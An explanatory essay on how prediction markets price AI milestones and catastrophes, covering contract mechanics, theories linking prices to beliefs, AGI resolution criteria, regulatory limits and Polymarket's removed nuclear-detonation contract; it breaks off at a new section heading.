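# Prediction markets on AI timelines and catastrophe: how market design affects price accuracy

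## What is a prediction market, and when is its price a probability?

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts whose payout depends on a future event. The usual contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not, so it trades between 0 and 100 cents. Journalists, researchers and the exchanges commonly read this price as a probability. If a contract on an AI milestone trades at 30 cents, for example, they read that as a 30% chance that the event will happen.

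People were betting on who would succeed the pope in the early sixteenth century, according to *The Wisdom of the Crowds* (Lux and Sapozhnikov, 2026), and the University of Iowa opened the first modern electronic prediction market in 1988. Lux and Sapozhnikov put trading volume at nearly $64 billion for 2025, with 2026 on pace for $325 billion, and estimate that sports account for about 90% of it. The rest is split among AI, elections, inflation figures and all other topics.

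Prediction markets are an awkward fit for AI milestones and catastrophic risks. Contracts on these events tend to take years to settle, few people trade them, and a severe enough disaster might leave nobody to pay. Where it could be wrong to read a price as a probability depends on what a trader buys and on what terms.

### One contract from listing to payout

An exchange could list a contract on the question "Will an AI company announce a fully automated AI researcher by 31 December 2030?" It would publish the question with its resolution criteria, the written rules for what counts as "fully automated" and whose announcement counts.

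On Polymarket, one of the two largest exchanges, traders bet against each other, not against a bookmaker who sets the odds. A contract has no shares or price until the first trade. Suppose Ana offers 60 cents for a Yes share and Ben then offers 40 cents for a No share. Because their offers add up to $1, the exchange creates one share for each of them and holds the dollar as collateral until the contract settles. If the announcement comes in time, Ana's share pays $1 and Ben's pays nothing; otherwise Ben gets the dollar.

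Since exactly one of the two shares pays, whoever holds both is sure of $1. Polymarket ties the pair to the dollar directly: a user can hand over $1 in the site's dollar token and receive one Yes and one No, or hand back a pair and receive the dollar. If Yes sold for 55 cents and No for 40, anyone could buy both for 95 cents and exchange them for $1. If they sold for 60 and 45, anyone could split a dollar into a pair and sell it for $1.05. Traders who do this push the two prices back towards a sum of $1. (Some Polymarket contracts can end in a split payout, with each side redeeming for a part of the dollar.)

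Traders in these markets therefore sell short by buying No. Paying 40 cents for No gives the same gains and losses as selling a Yes share at 60 cents. Kalshi, the other large exchange, treats two such orders as essentially the same action, according to its *Buying Yes vs Selling No*.

After the first trade, people post standing offers, which make up the order book. In an example from Kalshi's *The Orderbook*, the highest offer to buy Yes is 71 cents and the lowest offer to sell it is 74. Buying immediately therefore costs 74 cents for Yes or 29 cents (100 minus 71) for No. These two prices add up to $1.03, and the extra 3 cents is the spread. Kalshi's *Working with Event Contracts* says the sum can exceed $1.50.

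The single figure on a web page is therefore a convention. Polymarket displays the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer, so a bid of 34 cents and an offer of 40 cents appear as 37%. If the gap is wider than 10 cents, it displays the price of the last trade instead. For an AI contract with few traders, the "probability" on the screen may be a price at which nobody is currently willing to trade, or the price of a trade made before the latest news.

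Traders can sell before a contract settles. Someone who buys Yes at 40 cents and sells at 70 makes 30 cents whatever happens later, so a trader can profit in 2027 from a contract that settles in 2035, provided that other people have come to share her view by then.

Kalshi has required full collateral, so a trader can lose only the money she has put in. Her stake stays tied up until she sells or the contract settles, which is a real drawback when settlement is years away. On 22 September 2026, Kalshi asked its regulator, the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, to let certain users trade with borrowed funds (Keely, 2026, *Kalshi Seeks CFTC OK For Event Contract Margin Trading*). Only some contracts would qualify, according to Hoffman (2026), in *Kalshi to allow trading on borrowed funds*. The intended customers are institutions. A company official had said that they find full deposits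 prohibitive, according to The Paypers' *Kalshi secures margin trading licence for institutional use*.

### Four kinds of platform

Kalshi and Polymarket are real-money exchanges. Kalshi settles in US dollars under federal oversight, which restricts the contracts it may list. Polymarket settles on a blockchain. Lux and Sapozhnikov describe its main exchange as offshore and officially closed to Americans, though Polymarket has bought a licensed US exchange and begun to admit some US users there.

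The Iowa Electronic Markets and PredictIt, which grew out of universities, also use real money but cap how much each trader may stake. Much of the academic evidence on accuracy comes from small bets on elections in the Iowa markets.

People on Manifold trade with play money, which may matter less than one would expect. *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2006) describes a 2003 contest in forecasting American football games with almost 2,000 entrants. Two mock entries that copied market prices, one from a real-money exchange and the other from a play-money one, finished seventh and ninth. Unlike a question about 2035, however, a football game settles within days, so players soon find out whether they were right.

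Metaculus is a forecasting site, not a market. Forecasters enter probabilities, and the site combines and scores them. Nobody needs a counterparty or locks up collateral, so most distortions that come from trading cannot arise. But this also means nobody can make money by correcting a figure that looks wrong.

### When does the price equal the average belief?

Kalshi gives the usual argument for reading prices as probabilities. If many people thought an event was more likely than its price implied, they could buy Yes and expect a profit, so prices should end up at the true probabilities. This argument is loose because it leaves out how much each person buys, which determines how much their opinion affects the price.

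*Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (Manski, 2006) works this out for a simple case. Traders are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about expected winnings. Each has a fixed budget too small to move the price, and budgets are unrelated to beliefs. A trader puts her whole budget on Yes if her probability for the event is above the price, and on No if it is below, however large or small the difference.

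Suppose 100 such traders have $10 each and can trade a contract on some AI disaster. Eighty of them think the chance is 5% and twenty think it is 50%. At a price of 20 cents, the twenty spend their $200 on 1,000 Yes shares, and the eighty spend their $800 on 1,000 No shares at 80 cents each. The numbers of Yes and No shares match, so the market is in equilibrium at 20 cents, but the average belief is 14%. If the twenty had believed 90% instead of 50%, the average would have been 22% and the price would still have been 20 cents.

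In general, the price p settles where the fraction of traders who put the probability above p is itself equal to p. The price alone therefore puts bounds on the average belief but doesn't determine it. At a price of 20 cents, the average could be as low as 4%, if eighty of every hundred traders think the disaster impossible and the other twenty put it barely above 20%. It could be as high as 36%, if eighty put it barely below 20% and twenty are certain of it. For any price p, the mean lies between p² and 2p − p². In a 2004 draft, Manski applied these bounds to a contract on Saddam Hussein's removal from power by June 2003. It had traded at 75 cents, which was compatible with a mean belief from about 56% to 94%.

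Manski points out that the interval narrows near 0 and 1, and concludes that extreme prices are very informative about the mean belief. That is correct in percentage points, but for catastrophic risks the ratio between the interval's bounds is probably more relevant, and it grows as the price approaches 0. A price of 5 cents is compatible with a mean belief of 0.25% or of 9.75%, which differ by a factor of 39.

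Wolfers and Zitzewitz changed one assumption by giving traders logarithmic utility, which means each extra dollar matters less the more a trader already has. These traders never bet everything unless they are certain, and they bet more the further the price is from their belief. At price p, a trader with wealth y and belief q buys y(q − p) / (p(1 − p)) Yes shares, where a negative number means buying No. For supply to match demand, these purchases must sum to zero across all traders, which happens only when p equals the average of their beliefs weighted by wealth.

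With the same 100 people, the price is now 14 cents, which equals the mean belief. Each of the eighty buys about 7.5 No shares and each of the twenty buys about 30 Yes shares, so each side holds about 598 shares. But if the twenty had $40 each instead of $10, the two groups would be equally rich and the price would be 27.5 cents, even though nobody had changed their mind about the disaster.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz think this weighting may improve the forecast, because people with a history of good judgement should grow richer over time. That requires many rounds of settled bets. For AI contracts that take several years to settle, this process has hardly begun, and traders mostly bet money they made elsewhere.

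Which model is nearer the truth? Manski suggested in 2004 that his assumptions might be a best case for learning about beliefs from prices. Wolfers and Zitzewitz reply that they are the worst case, since nobody stakes a whole budget on a one-point disagreement. In their simulations, when beliefs spread over a range of 10 percentage points, price and mean belief typically differ by no more than a point under ordinary degrees of risk aversion. Their field data point the same way:

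- On the eve of the 2004 US election, a contract on President Bush's re-election stood at 55 cents while polls found that 62% of people thought him the likelier winner. Under every combination of risk attitude and belief distribution that they tried, these two facts implied a mean belief between 54% and 59%.
- In 1.4 million probability judgements from the football contest, real-money prices stayed close to the mean forecast. Where the two parted, prices lay further from 50 cents than the forecasts did, the opposite of the tendency in Manski's model.
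- In a survey on the chance that stocks would rise by 10% or more in a year, answers averaged 31% with a standard deviation of 25 points. With opinion that scattered, the simulated price depended heavily on how risk-averse the traders were.

The stock survey seems to me-too closely resemble opinion on AI for comfort.

People who have thought about AI catastrophe disagree at least as widely as those survey respondents. Their estimates run from well under 1% to more than 50%. Wolfers and Zitzewitz warn that prices may mislead when they are close to $0 or $1, when beliefs are especially dispersed, or when something constrains trading. A contract on AI catastrophe that trades at a few cents on an exchange with capped stakes meets all three conditions. Their reassurance is convincing for elections and football, but I would not extend it to such a contract.

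Under other assumptions, the price is a different average of traders' beliefs. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Price Interpretability of Prediction Markets*, show that the price converges to the geometric mean of beliefs when traders have exponential utility, meaning that their appetite for risk does not depend on their wealth. For two traders at 1% and 25%, that is about 5%, compared with an ordinary mean of 13%. Devanur, Dudík and colleagues (2015), in *Budget Constraints in Prediction Markets*, note that the price can be read as a weighted average of beliefs when only risk aversion limits trade, but that this may not hold when budgets limit trade.

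### The marginal trader

The economist Alex Tabarrok considered the dispute something of a red herring. In Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004), he wrote that nobody had claimed the price was the mean belief; the claim was that it predicts the event well, perhaps better than anything else. That is a fair reply where we can check the predictions. For AI catastrophe there is almost no record to check, so the case for trusting a price depends much more on the theory of how it forms.

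The marginal-trader hypothesis is the best-known explanation of how prices could beat average opinion. It says a market can be accurate even if most participants are biased, as long as a small group of alert traders buys when the price is too low and sells when it is too high. If enthusiasts bid a contract worth 25 cents up to 40, these traders sell to them until the price is back near 25. In *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, Maresca (2026) traces the finding to studies of the Iowa markets by Forsythe and colleagues (1992) and by Oliven and Rietz (2004).

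The Iowa market's record is consistent with the hypothesis but doesn't prove it. Maresca reports that across five presidential elections, the market was closer to the result than 74% of 964 polls, and its election-eve forecasts missed by 1.33 percentage points on average. Alert traders in that market knew they would collect their winnings within months. On an AI contract, they would also need enough money to trade against everyone else's mistakes, permission to stake it, and a return high enough to justify the wait.

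### Calibration and the Brier score

Prices are calibrated when they match how often the events happen, so about 10% of all contracts priced at 10 cents should pay. Calibration is a property of a collection of contracts, so no single contract can be well or badly calibrated. It is also a modest standard, because a forecaster who gives every event the same base rate can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing the events that will happen from those that won't.

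The Brier score also rewards giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. It is the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a market put 90% on an event that happened, 70% on one that did not, and 20% on another that did not. The differences are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, their squares are 0.01, 0.49 and 0.04, and the mean is 0.18. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The 70% forecast accounts for nearly all of the market's score.

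The football contest that Wolfers and Zitzewitz studied used the same idea, awarding 100 points minus 400 times the squared gap between a player's stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). A player therefore maximizes her expected score by stating her true belief.

The score discriminates poorly between forecasts of rare disasters. If one market prices a disaster at 1% and another at 5%, and the disaster does not happen, they score 0.0001 and 0.0025. The scores differ by only 0.0024 despite a fivefold disagreement about the danger, so it would take a great many comparable contracts to show which market was more accurate.

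### Which side does a pessimist take?

A pessimist about AI might buy either Yes or No in these markets, depending on the contract. One hypothetical contract pays Yes holders if an AI system causes a stated number of deaths by 2035, and trades at 4 cents. Another pays Yes holders if an AI system passes a stated test of research ability by 2030, and trades at 30 cents.

Someone who fears catastrophe buys Yes on the disaster for 4 cents. Someone who doubts that AI will progress much buys No on the milestone for 70 cents, and may well be trading with someone who fears fast, unsafe progress and buys Yes for 30 cents.

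The effect of any obstacle to trading therefore depends on the contract. A rule that makes No hard to buy keeps doubters out of the milestone market, so the price overstates how soon the milestone will arrive. In the disaster market, the same rule keeps out people who think the danger is exaggerated, so the price overstates the danger. An obstacle to buying Yes has the reverse effect in both markets. It keeps people who fear a catastrophe out of the disaster market, and it keeps people who expect the milestone out of the milestone market, whether they welcome it or dread it.

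## Which AI and catastrophe contracts are traded, and what do they pay on?

The AI contracts on the two large real-money exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket, are mostly about which company has the top-ranked model. Asterisk (2026) examined contracts on both exchanges between January 2024 and early March 2026 and kept 6,797 that could be useful to people who don't bet. Of these, 2,821 were about risks such as military strikes, bank failures and measles outbreaks. Trading in these risk contracts totaled $3.8 billion, with a median of $82,000 per contract.

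Asterisk counted AI contracts separately from the risk contracts and found only "some dozens" of them, with $25 million in volume, less than 1% of the amount traded on the risk contracts. The AI contracts paid on which labs would have the top models on certain dates, not on any kind of danger. The article's author runs an AI forecasting company and used its tools to sort the contracts. Someone else might draw the categories differently, but a gap this wide would probably remain.

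### The AI contracts

The best-known AI contracts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can. Solflare, a crypto wallet, republishes Kalshi's rules and prices in *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* and *When will any company achieve AGI?* ClearMarket, a site that tracks both Kalshi and Polymarket, covers the Polymarket equivalent in *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?*

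*Mercado de previsão já negocia US$8,7 milhões* (Lance!, 2026), from a Brazilian newspaper, and *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (吳, 2026), a Taiwanese report, give dated prices for contracts on the best model. Polymarket's page *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* covers the company's stock-market debut.

| Contract | Exchange | Price | Volume | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI announces AGI before 2027 | Polymarket | 12% | $78,000 | 3 June 2026, ClearMarket |
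| OpenAI announces AGI before 2027 / 2028 / 2030 | Kalshi | 15% / 26% / 44% | – | April 2026, Solflare |
| Any company announces AGI before 2029 / 2030 / 2031 | Kalshi | 64% / 71% / 73% | – | June 2026, Solflare |
| Best AI on 31 December 2026 | Kalshi | Claude 66.2%, ChatGPT 14.5%, Grok 9.4% | $8.72 million | 14 August 2026, Lance! |
| Best AI model at the end of October 2026 | Polymarket | Google 70%, Anthropic 23%, Meta 3.5%, OpenAI under 1% | – | 13 October 2026, 吳 |
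| Anthropic's valuation when it goes public | Polymarket | 65.5% for $1.50–1.75 trillion | $319,365 | 4 November 2026, Polymarket |

Kalshi's best-AI contract had more than a hundred times the trading volume of Polymarket's AGI contract. The AGI prices predate OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so they are a poor measure of opinion at the end of the year.

Kalshi's two AGI contracts were priced at 44% for an announcement by OpenAI before 2030 and 71% for one by any company. The prices were recorded two months apart, but the second contract should cost more in any case because thousands of companies could settle it, including some with no credibility.

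The Anthropic contract has seven valuation bands, each with its own Yes and No shares. On 4 November, buying one Yes share in each band cost 111.5 cents in total, although at most one of them could pay $1. The page displayed 7% for the $2.00 to $2.25 trillion band, but a Yes share in it cost about 11 cents.

An earlier Polymarket contract was on whether Anthropic would reach a valuation of $500 billion in 2026. In March, after the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, the price fell from 90% to 76% and then recovered to 83%, according to the March edition of Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. Traders in these contracts forecast what investors will pay. A high valuation is compatible with both safe and dangerous progress, so a pessimist about AI has no obvious side to bet on.

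Contracts on regulation tend to concern single measures. In April 2026, Struct's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* page, which shows Polymarket trading data, listed a contract on whether a moratorium on AI data centres would pass before 2027. In June, Struct listed one on whether Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 would return to US customers by 1 July, priced at 78% with $82,300 traded. Neither contract would pay out on an industry-wide pause.

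On 31 August 2026, the trading platform Crypto.com and the payments publication PYMNTS announced a newer venture, a prediction market on the use of AI (Webster, 2026, *AI Disruption Has Plenty of Opinions. Now It Has a Prediction Market*). Its contracts settle on monthly and quarterly measurements of AI adoption among consumers, businesses and public companies. PYMNTS's web page *The AI Prediction Market* calls the measurements independent, but PYMNTS produces them and helped to create the market. In early September, the contract titles on that page were still placeholders awaiting approval. Traders have to forecast PYMNTS's next published figure, including the effect of any change in how the firm surveys people.

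None of these contracts pays on a disaster caused by AI. Manifold and Metaculus have questions on human extinction, but nobody risks real money on them. In a real-money market, people who bet correctly on extinction might not be alive to collect.

### The catastrophe contracts

Contracts on other disasters have attracted money mainly when the disaster was in the news. Asterisk found 199 conflict contracts that settled daily or weekly, and says energy traders and shipping companies could use them. Disease contracts have attracted much less money. When Kalshi opened in July 2021, it listed weekly contracts on COVID-19 cases and vaccinations, which averaged $8,000 in volume. One was on whether Germany would exceed 35,000 cases in the last week of December. A week before the Omicron variant hit, it traded at 3%, and it paid out on Yes.

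One miss at 3% proves little, since events at that price should happen about one time in 33. But Asterisk reports several big misses in these contracts, and says no hospital system or disease agency took up the forecasts. More recent disease contracts also pay on case counts. Asterisk cites one on 10,000 US measles cases in 2026, and Defector's *Prediction Markets Are Betting On A Grim Future* mentions one on whooping cough. These contracts are easy to judge, but they are very different from a contract on the next pandemic.

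Polymarket has repeatedly listed contracts on a nuclear detonation. The crypto news site HODL FM puts their trading volume at nearly $700,000 for 2023 and over $1.7 million for 2025. Polymarket removed the 2026 version in March.

### Four ways to ask about AGI

Kalshi, Polymarket, Metaculus and Manifold all have questions about AGI, but their resolution criteria describe different events.

The AGI contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket depend on an announcement. Kalshi's OpenAI contract pays if the company announces that it has attained AGI, with OpenAI itself as the source. Polymarket also accepts an announcement by "an official representative of the company", according to the rules of the 2025 version on Struct. Traders could dispute who counts as an official representative, since a chief executive probably qualifies but an engineer may not. The questions on Metaculus and Manifold can resolve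 without a company announcement.

Contracts also differ in which claims count. Kalshi's any-company contract requires an explicit statement that the company has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI. Phrases such as "AGI-like", "AGI-level", "near-AGI" and "toward AGI" don't qualify. These exclusions make the contract easier to judge, but also make the payout depend on how the announcement is worded.

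Metaculus's question on the first general AI system requires one system to pass four tests. It must pass a long Turing test against judges trying to expose it and assemble a model car. It must also score at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice academic exams, and solve at least 90% of the programming problems in APPS on the first attempt. A system that could do every office job but not assemble the car would fail. The tests are also old, so developers may stop running them on new models, and a system could then meet the standard without anyone having checked.

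A series of Manifold questions comes closest to the ordinary meaning of AGI. It defines AGI as a system that can in theory perform any intellectual task a human can, and lists abilities such as planning and learning from experience. A person has to decide whether a given system fits this definition, so traders are forecasting that person's judgement as well as the technology.

Polymarket traders who disagree over an outcome turn to UMA, a blockchain-based arbitration system. Someone proposes an outcome and posts a bond, and the outcome stands unless another person challenges it. If a dispute persists, holders of UMA's tokens vote on it, with votes weighted by their holdings. The rules of Polymarket's AGI contract make OpenAI the primary source but also allow a consensus of credible reporting. ClearMarket gives the contract a C because it has several sources and no rule for resolving conflicts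 between them.

Careful wording can settle some of these matters in advance. Struct also lists a Polymarket contract on the release of GPT-6 by 30 September 2026, which paid only if the general public could use the model. A closed beta did not count, and neither did a product named GPT-5.5. But a product release is much easier to define than the arrival of general intelligence.

### Separating the contract from the event

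The difference between a contract and the event people care about can be written as a formula:

price = P(event) × P(Yes given event) + P(no event) × P(Yes given no event)

This assumes that the price equals the probability of a Yes payout. The assumption is often false for reasons unrelated to the contract's wording, but it is useful because it isolates the effect of the resolution criteria.

Suppose a trader thinks AGI has a 30% chance of arriving before 2030. She gives an 80% chance to a qualifying announcement if it does arrive, and a 25% chance to some company claiming it if it doesn't. A Yes share in the announcement contract is then worth 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.25 = 0.415, or 41.5 cents, to her.

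The second contract is on a bundle of tests that includes robotics. She thinks an AGI would have a 40% chance of passing the whole bundle in time, and a lesser system a 1% chance. A share is therefore worth 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.01 = 0.127, or 12.7 cents. Her fair prices for the two contracts differ by a factor of more than three, even though her belief about AGI is the same for both.

Turning a price back into a probability of the event requires the same two assumptions:

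P(event) = (price − P(Yes given no event)) / (P(Yes given event) − P(Yes given no event))

Polymarket's OpenAI contract was priced at 12 cents on 3 June 2026. Suppose that if OpenAI built AGI, there was a 60% chance it would announce it before the deadline. The price then implies a 2% chance of AGI if the chance of a false or premature announcement was 11%, but a 15% chance of AGI if the chance of such an announcement was 3.5%. Nobody can measure these announcement probabilities, so the price is consistent with a wide range of beliefs about AGI.

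How far technical news moves the price depends on how much more likely a company is to make the announcement with AGI than without it. If those probabilities are 60% and 11%, a 10-point rise in the chance of AGI adds only 4.9 cents to the price. If they were equal, technical news would not move the price.

Prices from early 2025 fit this account. Traders put the chance of OpenAI announcing AGI that year at 27% on Polymarket and 24% on Kalshi, while Manifold users put the chance of AGI itself at 14%. If an announcement could come only after AGI, it should have been no more likely than AGI. The platforms have different users, so wording may not explain the whole gap. OpenAI made no such announcement in 2025. About 1,000 people traded $358,000 on the Polymarket contract, according to Struct, and a No share cost 99.9 cents in the last trades.

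### GPT-6 Astra and the AGI contracts

In September 2026, one result was hard to judge under the AGI contracts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims that the new model saturates ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve, with a score of 99.9%. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, measured this score using a harness with features designed by OpenAI. A harness is the software that presents the task to a model and carries out its moves. On the foundation's standard harness, which it treats as the fair comparison, Astra scored 62.7%. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

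OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, declared the start of the "AGI era" at the launch (TechSpot, 2026). On 6 September, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that AGI had arrived and credited Astra. The same day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

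Read literally, the rules did not give anyone a Yes payout for these statements. Kalshi's any-company contract pays only if a company explicitly announces that it has achieved AGI itself. Brockman is plainly an official representative of OpenAI, but he said that an era had begun, which is not quite a claim that OpenAI has created AGI. Huang did make an explicit claim, but about another company's model. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports him saying that Astra had achieved the goal.

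Polymarket's contract seems to have stayed open. On 7 September, Benzinga's *Jensen Huang Saya AGI Has Arrived* (2026) discussed what bettors thought OpenAI would announce before 2027. That discussion would make little sense if Brockman's words had already settled the contract.

Astra's launch could have lowered the fair price even for traders whom it impressed. Suppose a trader initially saw a 5% chance of AGI by the deadline, a 60% chance of an announcement if it came and a 9% chance of one if it did not. Her fair price was 11.6 cents. After the launch, she raises the chance of AGI to 15%. But OpenAI had an excellent occasion to claim AGI and chose vaguer words, so she lowers the two chances of an announcement to 30% and 5%. Her fair price falls to 8.8 cents, although she now thinks AGI is three times as likely.

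Companies can have commercial reasons to say they have reached AGI, or to avoid saying so. The claim may attract customers, but a formal declaration can change a contract worth far more than any market on Polymarket. For example, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft at one time tied Microsoft's access to the technology to the arrival of AGI, which the two companies reportedly defined as a system able to generate $100 billion in profits.

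### Leaderboards and disputed outcomes

Exchanges use a leaderboard to avoid arguments about which AI is best. Kalshi's year-end contract settles on the ranking published by LM Arena. Lance! describes how visitors read answers from two unnamed AI models, vote for the better one and only then learn the models' names. A statistical method called Bradley–Terry converts millions of these votes into a strength score for each AI model, and beating a strong opponent raises the score more than beating a weak one.

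The contract pays the same dollar for a small lead as for a large one. On the Elo scale, which is also used in chess, the probability that a model beats one rated D points lower is 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)). A model with a 10-point lead therefore has a 51.4% chance of beating the lower-rated model.

Asterisk objects that Arena measures votes rather than performance on objective tasks, and that AI experts do not consider it credible. It adds that Kalshi's weekly versions cover too short a period to inform any decision. The October prices support the first objection. Traders gave OpenAI less than a 1% chance of having the best model at the end of the month, only weeks after the company released a system it called the most advanced in software engineering, science and several other fields. Polymarket's monthly contracts have also relied on Arena's rankings, so the traders' forecast and OpenAI's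 claim could both be correct. An Arena contract's price is therefore weak evidence of which lab is closest to a dangerous capability.

Anyone can look up the answer on a leaderboard, but when a contract depends on the meaning of a word, a dispute can hold up a great deal of money. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck* (Dina, 2026) describes a contract on a permanent peace deal with Iran. The parties reached an interim agreement in June 2026, and traders disagreed over whether it was permanent. At that point, a price of 40 cents would have meant a 40% chance that the arbiters would accept the agreement, and a reader could have learned almost nothing from it about the prospects for peace.

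Contracts on AGI are harder to resolve than contracts on elections or military strikes, because witnesses usually agree on whether those happened but people disagree about what would count as AGI. Brockman's "AGI era" is a small early example of that disagreement. The January 2026 edition of Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* acknowledged a lot of noise about disputed resolutions but judged that the exchanges had handled them as well as possible, which may be fair for elections and strikes. A contract on a disaster "caused by AI" would be at least as hard to resolve as one on AGI. If a person used a model to plan an attack, or a faulty system and careless operators both contributed to a disaster, the payout would depend on what counts as causing it, and few resolution criteria define that.

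### What the law allows exchanges to list

The US Commodity Exchange Act lets the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) prohibit an event contract that it finds contrary to the public interest. It can do so only if the contract involves activity that is unlawful under federal or state law, terrorism, assassination, war, gaming, or something similar that the CFTC has specified by rule.

The Commission's own Rule 40.11 is more direct, forbidding exchanges to list contracts that involve, relate to or refer to the five named subjects. It gives the Commission 90 days to review a doubtful case. In practice, an exchange can usually certify that a new contract complies and list it almost at once, so the rule's effect depends largely on whether the Commission objects.

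Kalshi fought the Commission over election contracts and won in federal court in September 2024. The Commission dropped its appeal in May 2025, as Defector recounts. It had meanwhile proposed to treat bets on elections, awards and sports as gaming and ban them as a class. It withdrew that proposal in February 2026 and requested public comments on new rules in March. The statute's list still included war, terrorism and assassination.

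Contracts on AGI announcements, model rankings, valuations and outbreaks of natural disease fall outside these categories. A contract on deaths from an AI-assisted terrorist attack would clearly fall within them. The status of a contract on an accident caused by an AI system is less clear because the accident may involve no crime, but an exchange's lawyers would have to consider the many ways the contract could pay. Disaster contracts are therefore legally riskier to list than milestone contracts.

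The international version of Polymarket has operated outside these restrictions. Bloomberg Government's *Polymarket's War Bets Draw Lawmaker Backlash and Legal Scrutiny* (2026) reported in January that most platforms refused direct bets on war, while Polymarket listed contracts on a Chinese invasion of Taiwan and on Russia capturing Ukrainian cities. Polymarket's limits come largely from public opinion. In October it withdrew a contract on whether prosecutors would charge any of the men accused in a Cornell University sexual assault case, after more than $450,000 in trades and a public outcry (Cohen, 2026, *Polymarket removes contract allowing wagers on fate of Cornell students*).

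### The Policy Analysis Market

The best-known cancelled market is the Policy Analysis Market, which DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, was preparing in 2003. It was cancelled before anyone could trade. Traders would have bet small sums on political, economic and military developments in eight Middle Eastern countries. Its designers hoped that prices would combine the knowledge of scattered experts.

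On 28 July Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan denounced the project as betting on terrorism, citing sample contracts on its website that included the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat and the overthrow of the king of Jordan. The Pentagon cancelled the market the next day, and John Poindexter, who ran the office responsible, resigned within weeks. Robin Hanson, an economist who helped design the market, has maintained that these examples were illustrations on a sample screen and not the market's main business. The episode shows how quickly a public sponsor will abandon a forecasting tool once people associate it with profiting from deaths, but it doesn't show whether such a market would have forecast well or encouraged violence.

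### The nuclear contract that Polymarket removed

Polymarket's contract on a nuclear detonation had deadlines of 31 March, 30 June and the end of 2026. Futurism's *Polymarket Quietly Takes Down Bet On Nuclear Detonation* dates the contract's first listing to November 2025. It cites Wall Street Journal figures showing that people traded $10,000 on the Friday before the US and Israel attacked Iran and almost $244,000 on the following Tuesday, 3 March, taking the total above $830,000. That Tuesday, Polymarket advertised on X that its traders saw a 22% chance of a detonation that year.

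Polymarket had removed its nuclear detonation contract by the next morning. The Block's *Polymarket removes nuclear detonation market after backlash* (2026) confirmed the removal on 4 March. Polymarket had archived the page rather than just closing the betting. 404 Media found this strange in *Polymarket Pulls Bet on Nuclear Detonation in 2026*, since many older settled bets remain on the site.

The contract paid on any nuclear detonation, including a test or an accident, according to TAG24's *Polymarket takes down shocking bet on nuclear detonation after widespread condemnation*, so the 22% was not the probability of an attack. If traders put, for example, 18% on a test or accident and, independently, 5% on an attack, the chance of at least one was 1 − 0.82 × 0.95, or about 22%. But Truthout's *Polymarket Takes Down Betting on Nuclear Detonation After Backlash* reported that users saw a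 22% chance of a bomb being "dropped" by 2027. A reader could easily have come away with an estimate of the chance of nuclear war several times higher than the traders' own.

### Should such contracts be banned?

Critics of the nuclear contract worried about moral hazard, because anyone holding Yes shares gains if the disaster happens and so has a reason to help cause it. The Daily Dot's *Polymarket quietly pulls nuclear detonation prediction market* quotes a user who complained that prediction markets create reality by "loading up financial incentives" for an event. Truthout reports a fear that bets could sway US officials' decisions.

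The usual reply, that nobody who controls a nuclear weapon would fire it for a share of $830,000, is convincing for acts with severe consequences for the person who commits them. It is less convincing when an official has to choose between two options that look about equally good, or when the contract can pay on something minor. Someone who can influence the date of a test explosion needs a much smaller bribe than someone who would have to start a war.

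By the same reasoning, the moral hazard is worse for AI milestones than for AI catastrophes. It would be absurd to build a dangerous system to win a bet, but a company's official representative can make an announcement in a minute. If that person could buy 50,000 Yes shares at 12 cents, $6,000 would become $50,000. However, only $78,000 had been traded on the contract by June, so an order of that size would have pushed the price up sharply, and the person would be risking a career worth more than the winnings. Still, listing rules aimed at war and terrorism do not address this kind of contract.

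Others object on grounds of decency, whatever the effect on anyone's behaviour. Dustin Gouker, an analyst of prediction markets whom the Daily Dot quotes, thought the small benefit of knowing the probability of nuclear use was outweighed by how terrible it is to let people speculate on it. He added that a market with little trading can send false signals, and that profiting from inside information is grotesque. (Inside information can also make a price more accurate, which is one reason why the argument about insiders is not simple.)

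Polymarket defended its war contracts by saying that it had spoken to people affected by the attacks, and that they had dozens of questions prediction markets could answer better than television news or X. Supporters of prediction markets can also point out that life insurance pays on death and is widely accepted. But insurance law generally requires the buyer to have a legitimate interest in the life insured, whereas an anonymous trader can profit from a city's destruction without having any such interest in the city.

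The case for tolerating an offensive contract depends on how much people learn from it. That case is fairly strong for contracts on conflicts, which Asterisk found were heavily traded and had identifiable users. Asterisk also found that AI contracts had too little value to guide a company or a policymaker. A well-worded contract on AI-caused deaths might be more useful than another on the Arena rankings, but it would also attract the objections that ended the nuclear contract.

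The threat of removal can distort a price. Suppose a trader puts the chance of a disaster at 10%. If the disaster is coming, she expects alarming news to cause outrage and thinks there is a 50% chance that the exchange will cancel the contract and refund her stake. Otherwise, she expects no cancellation. At a price p for a share that pays $1, her expected receipts are 0.10 × (0.5 × $1 + 0.5 × p), so she breaks even at about 5.3 cents. Without the risk of cancellation, she would break even at 10 cents. The nuclear contract disappeared in the same week that trading surged, so a pessimistic trader has some reason to make this calculation.

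## What happens to prices when pessimists cannot sell short?

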